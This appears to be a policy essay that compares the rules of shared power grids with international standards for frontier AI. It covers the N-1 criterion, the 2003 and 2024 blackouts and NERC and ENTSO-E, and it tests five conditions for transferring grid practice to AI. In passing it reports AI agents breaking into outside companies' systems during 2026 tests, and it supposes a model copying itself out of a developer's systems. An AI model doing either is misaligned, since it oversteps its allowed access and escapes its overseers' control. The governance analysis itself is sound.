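# What cross-border power grid rules can teach international AI safety standards

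## How countries come to share a power grid and its failures

Cross-border power grid rules are the technical and legal requirements that neighboring countries follow to run their electricity networks as a single system. They govern how heavily an operator may load its lines, how much spare generation it must hold, and what it must do for its neighbors when something breaks. North America and continental Europe each have such rules, which started as voluntary cooperation among electricity companies and became binding only after large blackouts.

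These regimes interest people who design international AI safety standards because such standards would also have to hold in several sovereign states at once. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An AI safety standard is a written requirement on how a developer tests, secures or releases a model, precise enough for an outsider to check compliance. One standard might require tests for help with biological weapons before release. Another might set a level of protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Readers need some physics to judge whether grid practice has anything to offer here.

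### Balance and frequency

Utilities cannot cheaply store electricity in large quantities, so power plants must produce it at the instant customers use it, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains. Batteries have eased this constraint since 2004 but have not removed it.

Large grids run mainly on alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. North America runs at 60 full cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and Europe at 50. Generators, heavy machines that spin in step with one another, set this frequency. When customers draw more power than the plants are feeding in, the extra energy comes from the machines' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. When plants produce too much, the machines speed up and the frequency rises. Small changes in frequency are normal, but large ones set off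 vibrations that can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, automatic devices cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the system from collapsing. Engineers call this load shedding.

Frequency is the same everywhere on a connected grid. If a large plant fails in Portugal, machines in Poland slow down within seconds. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for operating high-voltage grids, defines system frequency as one value that operators can measure in any part of the system, with only minor differences between places. Operators therefore learn of a shortfall even if nobody reports it, and nobody can hide one. But from a reading of 49.9 Hz, they can tell only that somebody is short of power, not who.

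A synchronous area is a set of connected power systems that run at one shared frequency, and it often crosses national borders. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counted three in North America. The eastern one covers two-thirds of the continental United States, and Canada from Saskatchewan to the Atlantic. The western one stretches from British Columbia and Alberta into a small part of Mexico, and the third covers most of Texas. NERC, the North American standards body, now counts four, with Quebec as a separate area. The European regulation of 2017 named five, of which Continental Europe is by far the largest. Synchronous areas can trade power with each other over direct-current links, which let each area keep its own frequency.

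Operators divide a synchronous area into control areas to find out who is short of power. One operator must keep each control area in balance, and meters record the power flowing in and out on every line that crosses the area's boundary. The operator compares these flows with the planned ones, allowing for the grid's frequency, to compute its imbalance, which is called the area control error. North America had about 140 control areas in 2003. NERC now calls them "balancing authority areas", and the term in EU law is "load-frequency control areas".

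In Europe, a company called a transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage grid of a country or region and keeps it in balance. TSOs work independently of the firms that generate and sell electricity, and must give all of them access to the grid on equal terms, according to ENTSO-E, the TSOs' European association. Most countries have one TSO, but Germany has four. In North America, utilities balance the grid in some regions and nonprofit regional organizations do so in others.

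### What countries gain by connecting, and what they give up

The strongest reason for countries to connect their grids is that they can save money by sharing backup capacity. Suppose two countries each rely on a 1,000-megawatt (MW) plant, with one megawatt supplying several hundred homes. Without a connection, each country must keep another 1,000 MW in reserve in case its plant fails. If they connect their grids, they can share a single 1,000 MW reserve, as long as they do not expect both plants to fail together. In *Integrating Power Systems across Borders*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) makes the more general point that larger systems have more varied supply and demand, so they need relatively fewer plants to meet peak demand, and they can reach cheaper sources of power.

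Cross-border power lines carry both traded electricity and emergency help. Canada and the United States buy and sell electricity over 34 active international lines, according to *After the Blackout* (2015), a paper from Canada's Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference. Those lines also give each country other routes for power when extreme weather or maintenance takes its own equipment out of service. The IEA's *Booklet of Best Practices on Regional Power System Interconnectivity* (2025) calls this a safety net that no national grid could provide alone without significant cost.

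Much of the help is automatic. According to the annual report for 2008 from UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators until 2009, all the connected partners first help steady the frequency when an imbalance appears, whoever is at fault. The party that caused the imbalance then has to correct it.

A country that joins a shared grid gives up control over its own wires. A gas company can direct its gas with valves, but a grid operator can steer alternating current only with devices too expensive for general use. The current spreads over every available path from plants to customers, and more of it takes the paths that resist it less. Contracts have no effect on how it divides. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) compares scheduled and actual flows for the hour before noon on that day. Traders had scheduled 240 MW from Greece to Albania, but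 758 MW flowed. They had scheduled 410 MW from Bosnia and Herzegovina to Montenegro, but 100 MW flowed the other way. Engineers call the unscheduled part loop flow. The flow on a TSO's lines therefore depends partly on deals it was not party to and on outages it may not know about.

### How one failure spreads

Power lines fail routinely. When lightning strikes a line or a tree touches it, the line "trips", meaning that protective switches called relays disconnect it before the fault can damage equipment. Its power shifts immediately to the remaining lines, which heat up, stretch and sag closer to the ground. If one of them sags into a tree or carries more current than its relay allows, it trips too, adding to the load on the rest. This process, called a cascading failure, may also lower voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes power along, and shut down power plants, until a whole region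 loses power or separates from the rest of the grid. The North American blackout of August 2003 and the European disturbance of November 2006 both spread through overloaded lines.

Suppose three identical lines, A, B and C, run side by side to a city, and each can safely carry 500 MW. The city draws 1,200 MW, so each line carries 400 MW and has 100 MW to spare. If A trips, B and C must carry 600 MW each, which is over their limit. If B trips next, C is left with all 1,200 MW and trips as well. The city then loses its supply because of a fault on one line.

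Operators can prevent this by loading the lines less. If the operator limits the total to 1,000 MW, each line carries 333 MW. When A trips, B and C carry 500 MW each, which is their limit, and the city keeps its power. This is the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid with N major components in service must keep working after losing any one of them. Every day, the operator may use only 1,000 of the 1,500 MW the lines could carry, and must meet the rest of the city's demand from closer plants, which may cost more. An operator that quietly used the other 500 MW would face no consequences on most days.

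After the first loss, the rule also requires the operator to prepare for the next one. B and C are now both full, so losing either would black out the city, and the operator has to restore its margin before another fault occurs. NERC's policy at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed at most 30 minutes for this. Here the operator would have to cut the flow to 500 MW by starting plants near the city and turning down distant ones or, as a last resort, by disconnecting customers. A few areas follow a stricter N-2 rule, for instance where a single lightning strike could take out two lines on the same towers.

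Suppose that lines A and B belong to one country, and that C and the city belong to its neighbor. The two countries' operators have agreed to hold the total to 1,000 MW. But the first country's operator has let trees grow under its lines, so on a hot afternoon A fails at 300 MW and B at 450 MW. A is carrying 333 MW and trips. B's load then rises to 500 MW, and it trips too. C receives 1,000 MW, twice its limit, and the city loses power. The city's operator had maintained C and done its calculations correctly, but those calculations relied on limits for A and B that the other operator had reported and then failed to maintain.

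Something similar happened in the Balkans on 21 June 2024. At 12:09 a major line inside Montenegro short-circuited on vegetation that had grown too close to it. The grid held, as the N-1 criterion requires, but it could no longer withstand the loss of the line between Albania and Greece. At 12:21 that line also short-circuited on vegetation. Three more lines, including one from Albania to Kosovo and another from Bosnia and Herzegovina to Montenegro, then carried about 20 to 30 percent more than their limits. Their relays disconnected all three in about half a minute, too fast for control room operators to intervene. By 12:24 voltage had collapsed, and Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and part of Croatia had lost power.

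For twelve minutes, the region was one fault away from a blackout, and the operators' screens did not show it. Their computers repeated the N-1 check every 15 minutes, but each modeled only its operator's own grid and some of the surroundings. The Montenegrin operator's model stopped at the line between Albania and Greece, and the Bosnian operator's stopped at Montenegro's border with Albania, so neither could test what would happen if the Albania–Greece line failed. The Albanian operator's model included the Montenegrin line that failed first but had not flagged its loss as critical. Better models might still not have been enough, because twelve minutes is much less than the half hour that North American operators had to restore their margin.

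Neither of the two short circuits caused the other, and ENTSO-E's report calls them distinct and independent, but that slightly understates what they had in common. Both lines ran past untrimmed vegetation during the same record heat, when air conditioning made up around a third of the region's electricity use. The N-1 criterion gives least protection against failures that share a cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force had warned twenty years earlier that when several components fail in one area, the failures are more likely to be linked than random, and that planners should have foreseen them.

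### The institutions

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces North America's reliability standards, which are technical rules for planning or operating the high-voltage grid, written so that compliance can be checked. Electric utilities founded NERC in 1968 as a voluntary council, in response to a large blackout in the Northeast in 1965. It is still a private nonprofit. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024), a critical study by the law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman, treats NERC as a self-regulatory organization, which is a private industry body whose rules bind its members under the supervision of a government agency.

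In the United States that agency is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When NERC proposes a standard, FERC can approve it or remand it (send it back for revision), but cannot rewrite it. FERC has no authority in Canada, where the provinces are mainly responsible for grid reliability. Provincial authorities such as the Alberta Utilities Commission and Quebec's Régie de l'énergie adopt, alter or reject NERC's standards under their own laws. Canada's federal government handles electricity exports and the power lines that cross the international border.

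The European side is older. Its first association of grid operators, UCPTE, dates from a meeting in Paris on 23 May 1951, according to UCTE's *The 50 Year Success Story*. *Ideas, Individuals and Institutions*, a history of European electricity cooperation, describes it as more informal and technical than the United Nations and the economic bodies of the postwar years. Under its later name, UCTE, it issued the operating standards for continental Europe. ENTSO-E's *The Union for the Co-ordination of Transmission of Electricity* reports that in its last year UCTE represented 29 operators from 24 countries, whose grids served about 500 million people at one shared frequency.

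UCTE dissolved on 1 July 2009 and handed its operational work to ENTSO-E, the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity. ENTSO-E has 40 member TSOs from 36 countries and, unlike UCTE, a mandate under EU law. Its members include operators from outside the EU, such as those of Switzerland, Norway and Serbia, and Ukraine's operator joined in January 2024.

The counterpart on the government side is ACER, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators. It brings together the national authorities that regulate the TSOs, and when they cannot agree on a common method or set of terms, ACER decides for them. It also helps investigate major failures. ACER and the region's regulators served with ENTSO-E on the expert panel that investigated the Balkan blackout. The panel worked from data that ENTSO-E's own experts had collected.

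## Testing the comparison between power grids and frontier AI

Countries follow grid rules partly because breaking them can black out their own cities along with their neighbors'. No similar risk ties an AI developer in California to one in China. Anyone borrowing a grid rule for AI therefore needs to know which features of a shared grid made the rule work, and whether AI has them too. Most people who have compared the two fields were asking other questions.

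### Earlier comparisons

Christopher Covino, a US cyber policy adviser, made the closest comparison in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He proposed that Congress treat AI as it treats the grid, where NERC writes and enforces standards while FERC approves them and can ask for new ones. He objected to a Senate plan that put duties on businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, but not on developers. A conventional federal regulator for developers seemed impossible to him, but he thought supervised self-regulation might win support from both parties and, in time, from the companies. He thought the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could become the AI equivalent of NERC.

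Covino expected critics to object that companies regulating themselves would capture the standards body and keep its standards lax. He answered that Congress should appoint a technically competent agency to supervise it and give civil society a say. He also conceded that the grid's self-regulation took decades to evolve, which seems to me the more serious problem for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

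*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) also uses grid reliability as a precedent, though its main model is FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a body of that type, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas would directly copy NERC's committee of industry engineers, which can report new risks straight to the board. He would also give the AI supervisor FERC's power to order a standard on a particular subject. FERC has no way to penalize a poor response, so Thomas would add a deadline and let the supervisor impose its own rule if the industry body failed to respond adequately. He models this last power on the Securities and Exchange Commission's ability to rewrite FINRA's rules.

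A Cato Institute commentary from August 2026 warns against copying any such regulator wholesale for AI. It criticizes FINRA, but its argument also applies to NERC. It argues that a single private body that writes standards, inspects companies, judges disputes and imposes penalties will come under ever closer government control until it loses the speed that justified it. The commentary recommends separating these functions and deciding who should perform each one.

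All three proposals concern a single country. Congress could force every developer in the United States to join a new body, but no legislature can force American, French and Chinese developers to join one together. The relevant part of grid history for this problem is the cross-border part, which none of the three proposals uses.

Other writers have taken different lessons from energy. *Assured autonomy (2025)* presents the grid as a model of engineering because operators plan for rare and terrible events and build monitoring and fallback into their designs, but the paper is mainly about how to build AI into systems like the grid. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, published four lessons from energy and climate policy in 2026. It argued that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy, that communities hosting data centers should share in the gains, that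 governments should save part of any huge AI profits as Norway and Alaska save oil money, and that they should plan early for job losses. These are sensible points about what a government owes its own citizens, but they have nothing to do with reliability standards.

The early history of electricity is a closer comparison. After overhead wires killed people in New York in the 1880s, the city forced companies to bury them. Thomas Edison used the same deaths to argue for a ban on alternating current, which his competitors sold. Fire insurers published wiring rules in 1881, long before most governments did, and later charged less to insure buildings that followed them. So accidents can lead to regulation, and companies will try to turn it against their rivals. But bad wiring in one city did not endanger people in another, so this history is about product safety. The problem of a shared system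 came later.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and found that much of their value did not depend on close similarity, although critics of such comparisons often object that AI is too different. If a policy worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI, finding out why is itself useful. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a compatible result for rules on how people use finished models. It compares these rules with aviation safety reporting, arms control and banks' identity checks on customers, and concludes that none fits exactly but each has parts worth borrowing. The same is probably true of grids, so the comparison needs a test that can accept some grid mechanisms and reject others.

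### Five transfer conditions

Five features of shared grids explain most of why their rules work:

1. One member's failure harms the others.
2. A shared quantity shows the state of the system.
3. Members can trace a deviation to its source.
4. Membership brings a benefit that the others can withhold.
5. Members can show their data without losing a decisive advantage.

Few grid mechanisms depend on all five conditions. Joint investigations, for instance, need members to open their records but could work without a shared quantity. If AI does not meet one condition, that rules out only the mechanisms that depend on it.

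### Harm that crosses borders

Governments tolerate foreign influence over their grids because a careless neighbor can cause blackouts at home, as in the Balkans in June 2024. Without that exposure, each country could set its own standards and bear the consequences.

Unlike power grids, AI systems are not physically joined, so if a developer in one country skips a safety test, no server in another country slows down. But models, stolen weights and attacks do cross borders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives early examples. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers only, and within a week other people had posted them on several websites. Where a developer kept its weights private, competitors commonly matched or beat its announced results within one or two years. Thieves can also take a model before release,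 so a rule that applies only at release comes too late to stop them. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

I think this reply shows that harm can spread, but not that AI developers have the same incentives as grid operators. A grid operator that neglects its lines is likely to black out its own customers, while a developer may lose little when somebody on another continent misuses a copy of its model. Countries can also disconnect from a neighbor's grid if it becomes too dangerous, at some loss to themselves, but they have no similar way to cut off model weights that are already on the internet.

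AI systems may come to depend on each other more tightly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI (2025)* describes how failures could cascade among AI systems that communicate with one another. It cites Italy's 2003 blackout, in which the power failure spread into the communication network and made the cascade worse. Such cascades among AI systems are still mostly a forecast. On present evidence, AI meets the condition, but the link is looser than on a grid and gives the careless party less reason to take care.

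### A shared measure

The shared measure on a power grid is frequency. Anyone can measure it at a wall socket, and engineers know roughly how far it can fall before equipment is damaged, so members do not have to rely on each other's assurances that the grid is safe.

AI has no measurement that describes the whole system, as frequency does for a power grid. Test scores are the natural candidate, but even perfect tests would describe only one model at a time. Experts also disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a clinical trial or the airworthiness of a plane, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* observes. Government institutes are working on this. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes joint guidance on making evaluations comparable, including the settings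 testers use to run a model and the criteria they use to score its answers.

Physical quantities are easier to agree on. Thomas would start from the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, but admits that this measures a model's scale and not what it can do. Another option is electricity use. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling and transformers, and is hard to hide or move. But according to *The Tragedy of Productivity (2025)*, its owner can explain the consumption away as cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing or ordinary cloud services. Outsiders who monitor the power lines can therefore detect a large computing site, but can't tell what it is training.

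Nobody knows where the danger threshold for frontier AI lies, either. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When they do not know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Mengesha argues that AI developers are in the same position. AI harms are also harder to classify than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks. For example, nobody has settled how serious it would be if a model copied itself out of a company's systems and then did nothing further.

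AI fails this condition today, but the failure matters less than it might seem, because frequency does not reveal every danger on a grid either. Losing a line does not by itself unbalance production and consumption, so the frequency could not have shown the Balkan operators that they were one fault away from a blackout. Operators depend on computer models and data from their neighbors to detect that kind of danger, and AI regulators would have to depend on such methods for nearly everything.

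### Tracing a failure to its source

Grid operators do this with the area control error. If a 900 MW plant fails in one of three connected countries of equal size, the frequency drops, and the remaining plants in each country automatically add 300 MW. The country that lost the plant then imports 600 MW more than planned, while each neighbor exports 300 MW more.

Everyone can calculate from the size of the frequency drop that each country should be contributing 300 MW. Both neighbors are doing so, so their area control error is zero. The country that lost the plant should be sending out an extra 300 MW but is taking in an extra 600 MW, so its error is 900 MW, the size of the lost plant. Each cross-border line also has an operator at both ends, so neither can easily lie about the flow. Without this arithmetic, a rule that the party at fault must restore the balance would lead to disputes over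 who was at fault.

The AI equivalent of a metered border is the boundary of a developer's servers. A developer that lets customers use a model only through those servers can record which account made each request. But only the developer holds the records, and it has reason to interpret them in its own favor.

Outside that boundary, tracing becomes much harder. Anderljung and colleagues describe Alpaca, a model that Stanford University researchers built in March 2023 to try to recreate ChatGPT. The researchers took Meta's LLaMA and trained it further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They soon took Alpaca offline but left the code and instructions public. If a later model built this way helped someone carry out an attack, investigators would have to divide the fault between the company that trained the original model, the company whose model supplied the answers,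 the people who did the further training, and the user. They might not even learn which copy the attacker had used.

Thomas suggests a partial remedy for models with public weights. A government agency would keep a register of models that have passed its tests, and any business offering one would have to swear that it had not weakened the safeguards. This would help with businesses that identify themselves, but attackers would not come forward. AI meets this condition when a model stays on its developer's servers and the developer cooperates, but I doubt that it can for models that anyone can download.

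### A benefit to withhold

Countries on a shared grid save money by pooling their reserves, while a country outside it has to pay for its own. This saving gives operators a reason to join and, because they could lose it, to follow the rules. Only members benefit, because power moves only over lines that somebody has agreed to connect.

Safer AI benefits people whether or not their country has joined an agreement. Mengesha describes preparation for AI failures as a public good whose benefits are spread widely, while the burden falls on the developers that slow down, limit what they release or keep emergency staff on standby. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In its game-theoretic analysis, racing ahead is each developer's dominant choice, meaning that it gives the developer the best result whatever the others do. On that view, an agreement that relied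 on good intentions would not last long.

Governments would have to create the missing benefit, and the obvious one is access to customers. EU regulators can already restrict a model's access to the European market. Thomas proposes that American law bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until the new standards body has certified it. He admits that determined users will still get access to uncertified models, but expects the rule to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume.

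Thomas also reports a longer-term idea from Google, under which each country would test its own companies' models and accept the other countries' approvals. This proposal is the most similar to the shared reserve, because only developers in member countries would avoid separate tests in every market. That benefit would not matter to a developer that gives its weights away or works only for its own country's army. AI therefore does not naturally meet this condition, but governments could create the incentive for companies that want to sell abroad.

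### Showing data to rivals

Grid operators can share information with each other at little commercial risk. A European TSO has its own territory and sells no electricity, so it loses no customers when it shows a neighbor its flows, planned outages and line limits. In the decades when NERC was a voluntary council, regulated monopolies ran almost all of North America's electricity supply, so they too risked little by sharing information. Operators need this information because their safety calculations are only as accurate as their data on the surrounding grid, as the Balkan blackout showed.

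Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and the facts that matter for safety often matter commercially too. For example, the results of a test for dangerous abilities show a rival how capable the next model is. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They did not conclude the deal, even though public models are the least sensitive ones a developer has, since competitors can already use them.

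Developers have been more willing to give model access to a government body that does not compete with them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only the information they clearly need and let few people see it. The AI Security Institute summarizes a piece in which Canada's institute calls for evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards.

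Sharing safety information is harder between rival states. Hatz discusses Ding's study of US nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Sharing information about the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests in the United States. States might also abuse a channel meant for safety information. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance (2026)* proposes an early-warning system modeled on financial regulation, and one of the failure modes it lists for this system is that the coordinator uses safety reports as cover for spying on developers' capabilities.

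Of the five conditions, I expect this one to cause the most trouble for an agreement that includes rivals. Developers can share test methods fairly freely, and perhaps pass-or-fail results without further detail. Requiring them to open their models or training records would take an intermediary that both sides trust, which grid operators have seldom needed.

### AI rules at the end of 2026

No existing set of AI rules binds developers in all the leading countries. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, and fine providers that do not comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The rules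 cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web.

The extent of these powers is still uncertain. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms, the Commission questioned both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the EU's rules do not apply to a model during some of the tests in which it might do harm.

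Some US states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, summarizes their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028. A developer could therefore have to report one incident twice, on different deadlines, within the United States.

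China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. It is too early to say which developers these plans will bind or how strictly.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, is the only standing international group of government testers. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in 2026, but following it is voluntary.

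The network's members do not treat it as neutral either. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said the American institute would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests. The British institute, one of the most experienced members, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It relies on goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn is under threat.

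## How blackouts turned voluntary rules into binding ones

For most of their history, grid rules were voluntary. An operator that ignored the N-1 criterion might anger its neighbors, but it faced no fine. The United States made its rules binding in 2007, and continental Europe did so in stages between 2005 and 2017. Large blackouts preceded both changes, but several earlier blackouts had not changed the law, and people on both continents had begun work on binding rules before the blackouts of 2003. This history therefore gives only limited support to the idea that binding AI rules will follow a disaster.

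### Peer pressure

On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines that carried power from a generating plant to the Toronto area. The load on the line had passed the relay's 375 MW setting, which the operators did not know. The other four lines tripped within 2.5 seconds. The disturbance spread across the border, and 30 million people in Ontario and the northeastern United States lost power for up to 13 hours, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

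Congress could have responded with the Electric Power Reliability Act, a 1967 proposal that NERC lists among the milestones in its history, but the bill never passed. Instead, the utilities founded NERC in 1968 on the advice of the federal power regulator, building on an informal committee that had been writing voluntary operating guides since 1962. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that the new council relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get its members to comply. Most utilities were monopolies that could pass the cost of being careful on to their customers.

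Large blackouts continued under this system. One in 1977 cut off 9 million people in New York City for up to 26 hours, and one on the West Coast in 1982 affected 5 million. Two more hit the West in the summer of 1996. The second, on 10 August, cut off 7.5 million people and over 28,000 MW of demand, more demand than the 1965 blackout. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003), an article in the engineering press, was therefore generous in judging that the system had worked reasonably well for 37 years.

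The August 1996 blackout also began with lines sagging into untrimmed trees. For the next hour, operators did not know that the grid could no longer withstand another loss. Investigators of earlier outages had advised utilities to watch trees closely after a good growing season and to be wary of cutting maintenance budgets. Utilities did not have to follow this advice, and the Task Force later found that NERC had no effective way to track which of them did.

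By then governments were opening the electricity business to competition, which weakened the reasons to comply. A small group of experienced utilities with spare capacity on their lines gave way to many more companies making shorter-term deals over fuller lines. Utilities became less willing to spend money on reliability work that brought in no revenue, such as tree trimming, because competing on price gave them a reason to skimp that monopolies don't have.

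In January 1997, five months after the second western blackout, a task force advising the US energy secretary began to study reliability in a competitive market. NERC set up its own panel that August. Both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory and enforceable. NERC's panel wanted an organization with the authority to set standards, measure compliance and enforce the standards. The organization would have a board independent of the companies, and government agencies would supervise it. Industry engineers would still supply the technical knowledge. The design borrowed heavily from how the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the private bodies that police stockbrokers.

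Turning this design into a bill took another year, mainly because people disagreed about the role of regional bodies and how to divide authority between the states and the federal government. NERC's board approved a compromise text on 1 February 1999. The trade associations of private utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers supported it, as did the Canadian Electricity Association and the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress put the text into several larger bills to restructure the electricity industry, but none passed.

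### 14 August 2003

August 14, 2003, was a hot but ordinary day in northern Ohio, and the local utility, FirstEnergy, had handled higher demand before. The first problem came shortly after noon, when a computer model at MISO, the regional organization that monitored FirstEnergy's part of the grid, began giving unreliable results. An analyst corrected the fault but forgot to turn the model's automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

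At 13:31 a large generating unit near Cleveland shut down. FirstEnergy did not check which further losses its grid could survive. At 14:02 a power line in southern Ohio hit a tree and went out of service. This hardly affected FirstEnergy's grid, but nobody entered the outage in MISO's model, so the model failed again after staff restarted it.

At about 14:14 the alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, and the operators did not realize it for over an hour. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and were restarting them, but investigators found no sign that the staff told the control room.

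At 15:05 the grid could still have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. Then a high-voltage line carrying 44 percent of its rated load touched a tree and failed. FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 criterion, and its operators did not know the line was out. A second line hit a tree at 15:32, at 88 percent of its rating, in view of a crew trimming trees nearby. A third followed at 15:41, at 93 percent. All three lines failed below their rated load because trees had grown, over years, into space that the company was supposed to keep clear.

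The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, within the 30 minutes that NERC allowed for restoring the margin, so even a utility that followed the rule could have been too late. FirstEnergy never started restoring the margin. When a neighboring utility called about trouble on a line the two companies shared, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant. The company had not trained its operators adequately for emergencies, and they missed similar clues in several other calls.

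One of the operators noticed at 15:42 that the alarms were dead. By then the smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland were starting to fail under the extra load. The Task Force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider cascade until 16:05:57, when another major line tripped. Cutting off some customers in the area would have reduced the load on that line. After it tripped, the failure spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York too quickly for anyone to intervene, and more than 508 generating units shut down within about seven minutes.

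The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand and affected an estimated 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada's economic output fell 0.7 percent in August.

NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR soon afterwards that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. Both turned out to be true. NERC identified seven violations. Four were by FirstEnergy, which failed to restore its margin in time, warn its neighbors, use its grid analysis tools, and give its operators adequate monitoring equipment. The other three concerned MISO and PJM, the coordinator of the neighboring part of the grid.

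None of the seven violations was about trees, because NERC had no specific rule on trimming them. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry. Making the existing rules binding would therefore not have directly addressed the contact with trees that disconnected all three lines. This may be why the Task Force said only that clear standards with mandatory compliance "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

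### From draft to law

The first of the Task Force's 46 recommendations, in April 2004, was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The Task Force urged Congress to pass the reliability provisions already in two pending energy bills, but Congress took more than a year to pass them. An energy bill containing the provisions had stalled in the Senate in November 2003, largely over an unrelated dispute about legal protection for the makers of a gasoline additive.

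The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005, nearly two years after the blackout. According to First and Faugust, it incorporated NERC's 1999 compromise text almost verbatim. Within about eighteen months, FERC set up a reliability office, wrote the procedures, certified NERC as the standards body and approved its first 83 standards. Compliance with those standards became mandatory in 2007. FERC could move this fast because, by NERC's account, NERC and the industry had already spent several years turning decades of guides and policies into rules precise enough to enforce.

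Ontario made its grid standards mandatory in 2002, before any other jurisdiction in North America, according to the Energy and Mines Ministers' Conference. A year later it lost power anyway because of trees and a broken alarm in Ohio, where the rules were still voluntary. The most useful lesson for anyone designing international standards may be that Ontario's binding rules gave its people little protection from a neighbor without them.

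### Europe

Continental Europe's grid operators independently came to the same view of peer pressure. UCTE's *Annual Report 2007* explains that peer pressure had worked between companies that owned both power plants and grids, but was no longer adequate once reforms had separated the two businesses. In 2001 UCTE began to turn fifty years of recommendations into a single rulebook, the Operation Handbook. In October 2002 a forum of European regulators in Rome asked UCTE to develop "progressively more binding rules", according to conclusions reprinted in UCTE's *Annual Report 2003*. Both steps came before the European blackouts that people now associate with those rules.

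Italy's blackout came on 28 September 2003. At about 3 a.m. a line in Switzerland that carried power toward Italy discharged into a tree. Its load shifted to a second Swiss line, which could carry the excess for only about 15 minutes. About ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination center telephoned the Italian operator and asked it to cut imports by about 300 MW. Italy did so, but the reduction was too small. At 3:25 the second line also discharged into a tree. Italy's other connections to its neighbors tripped within seconds, and a few minutes later the blackout covered the whole country except Sardinia. More than 50 million people lost power.

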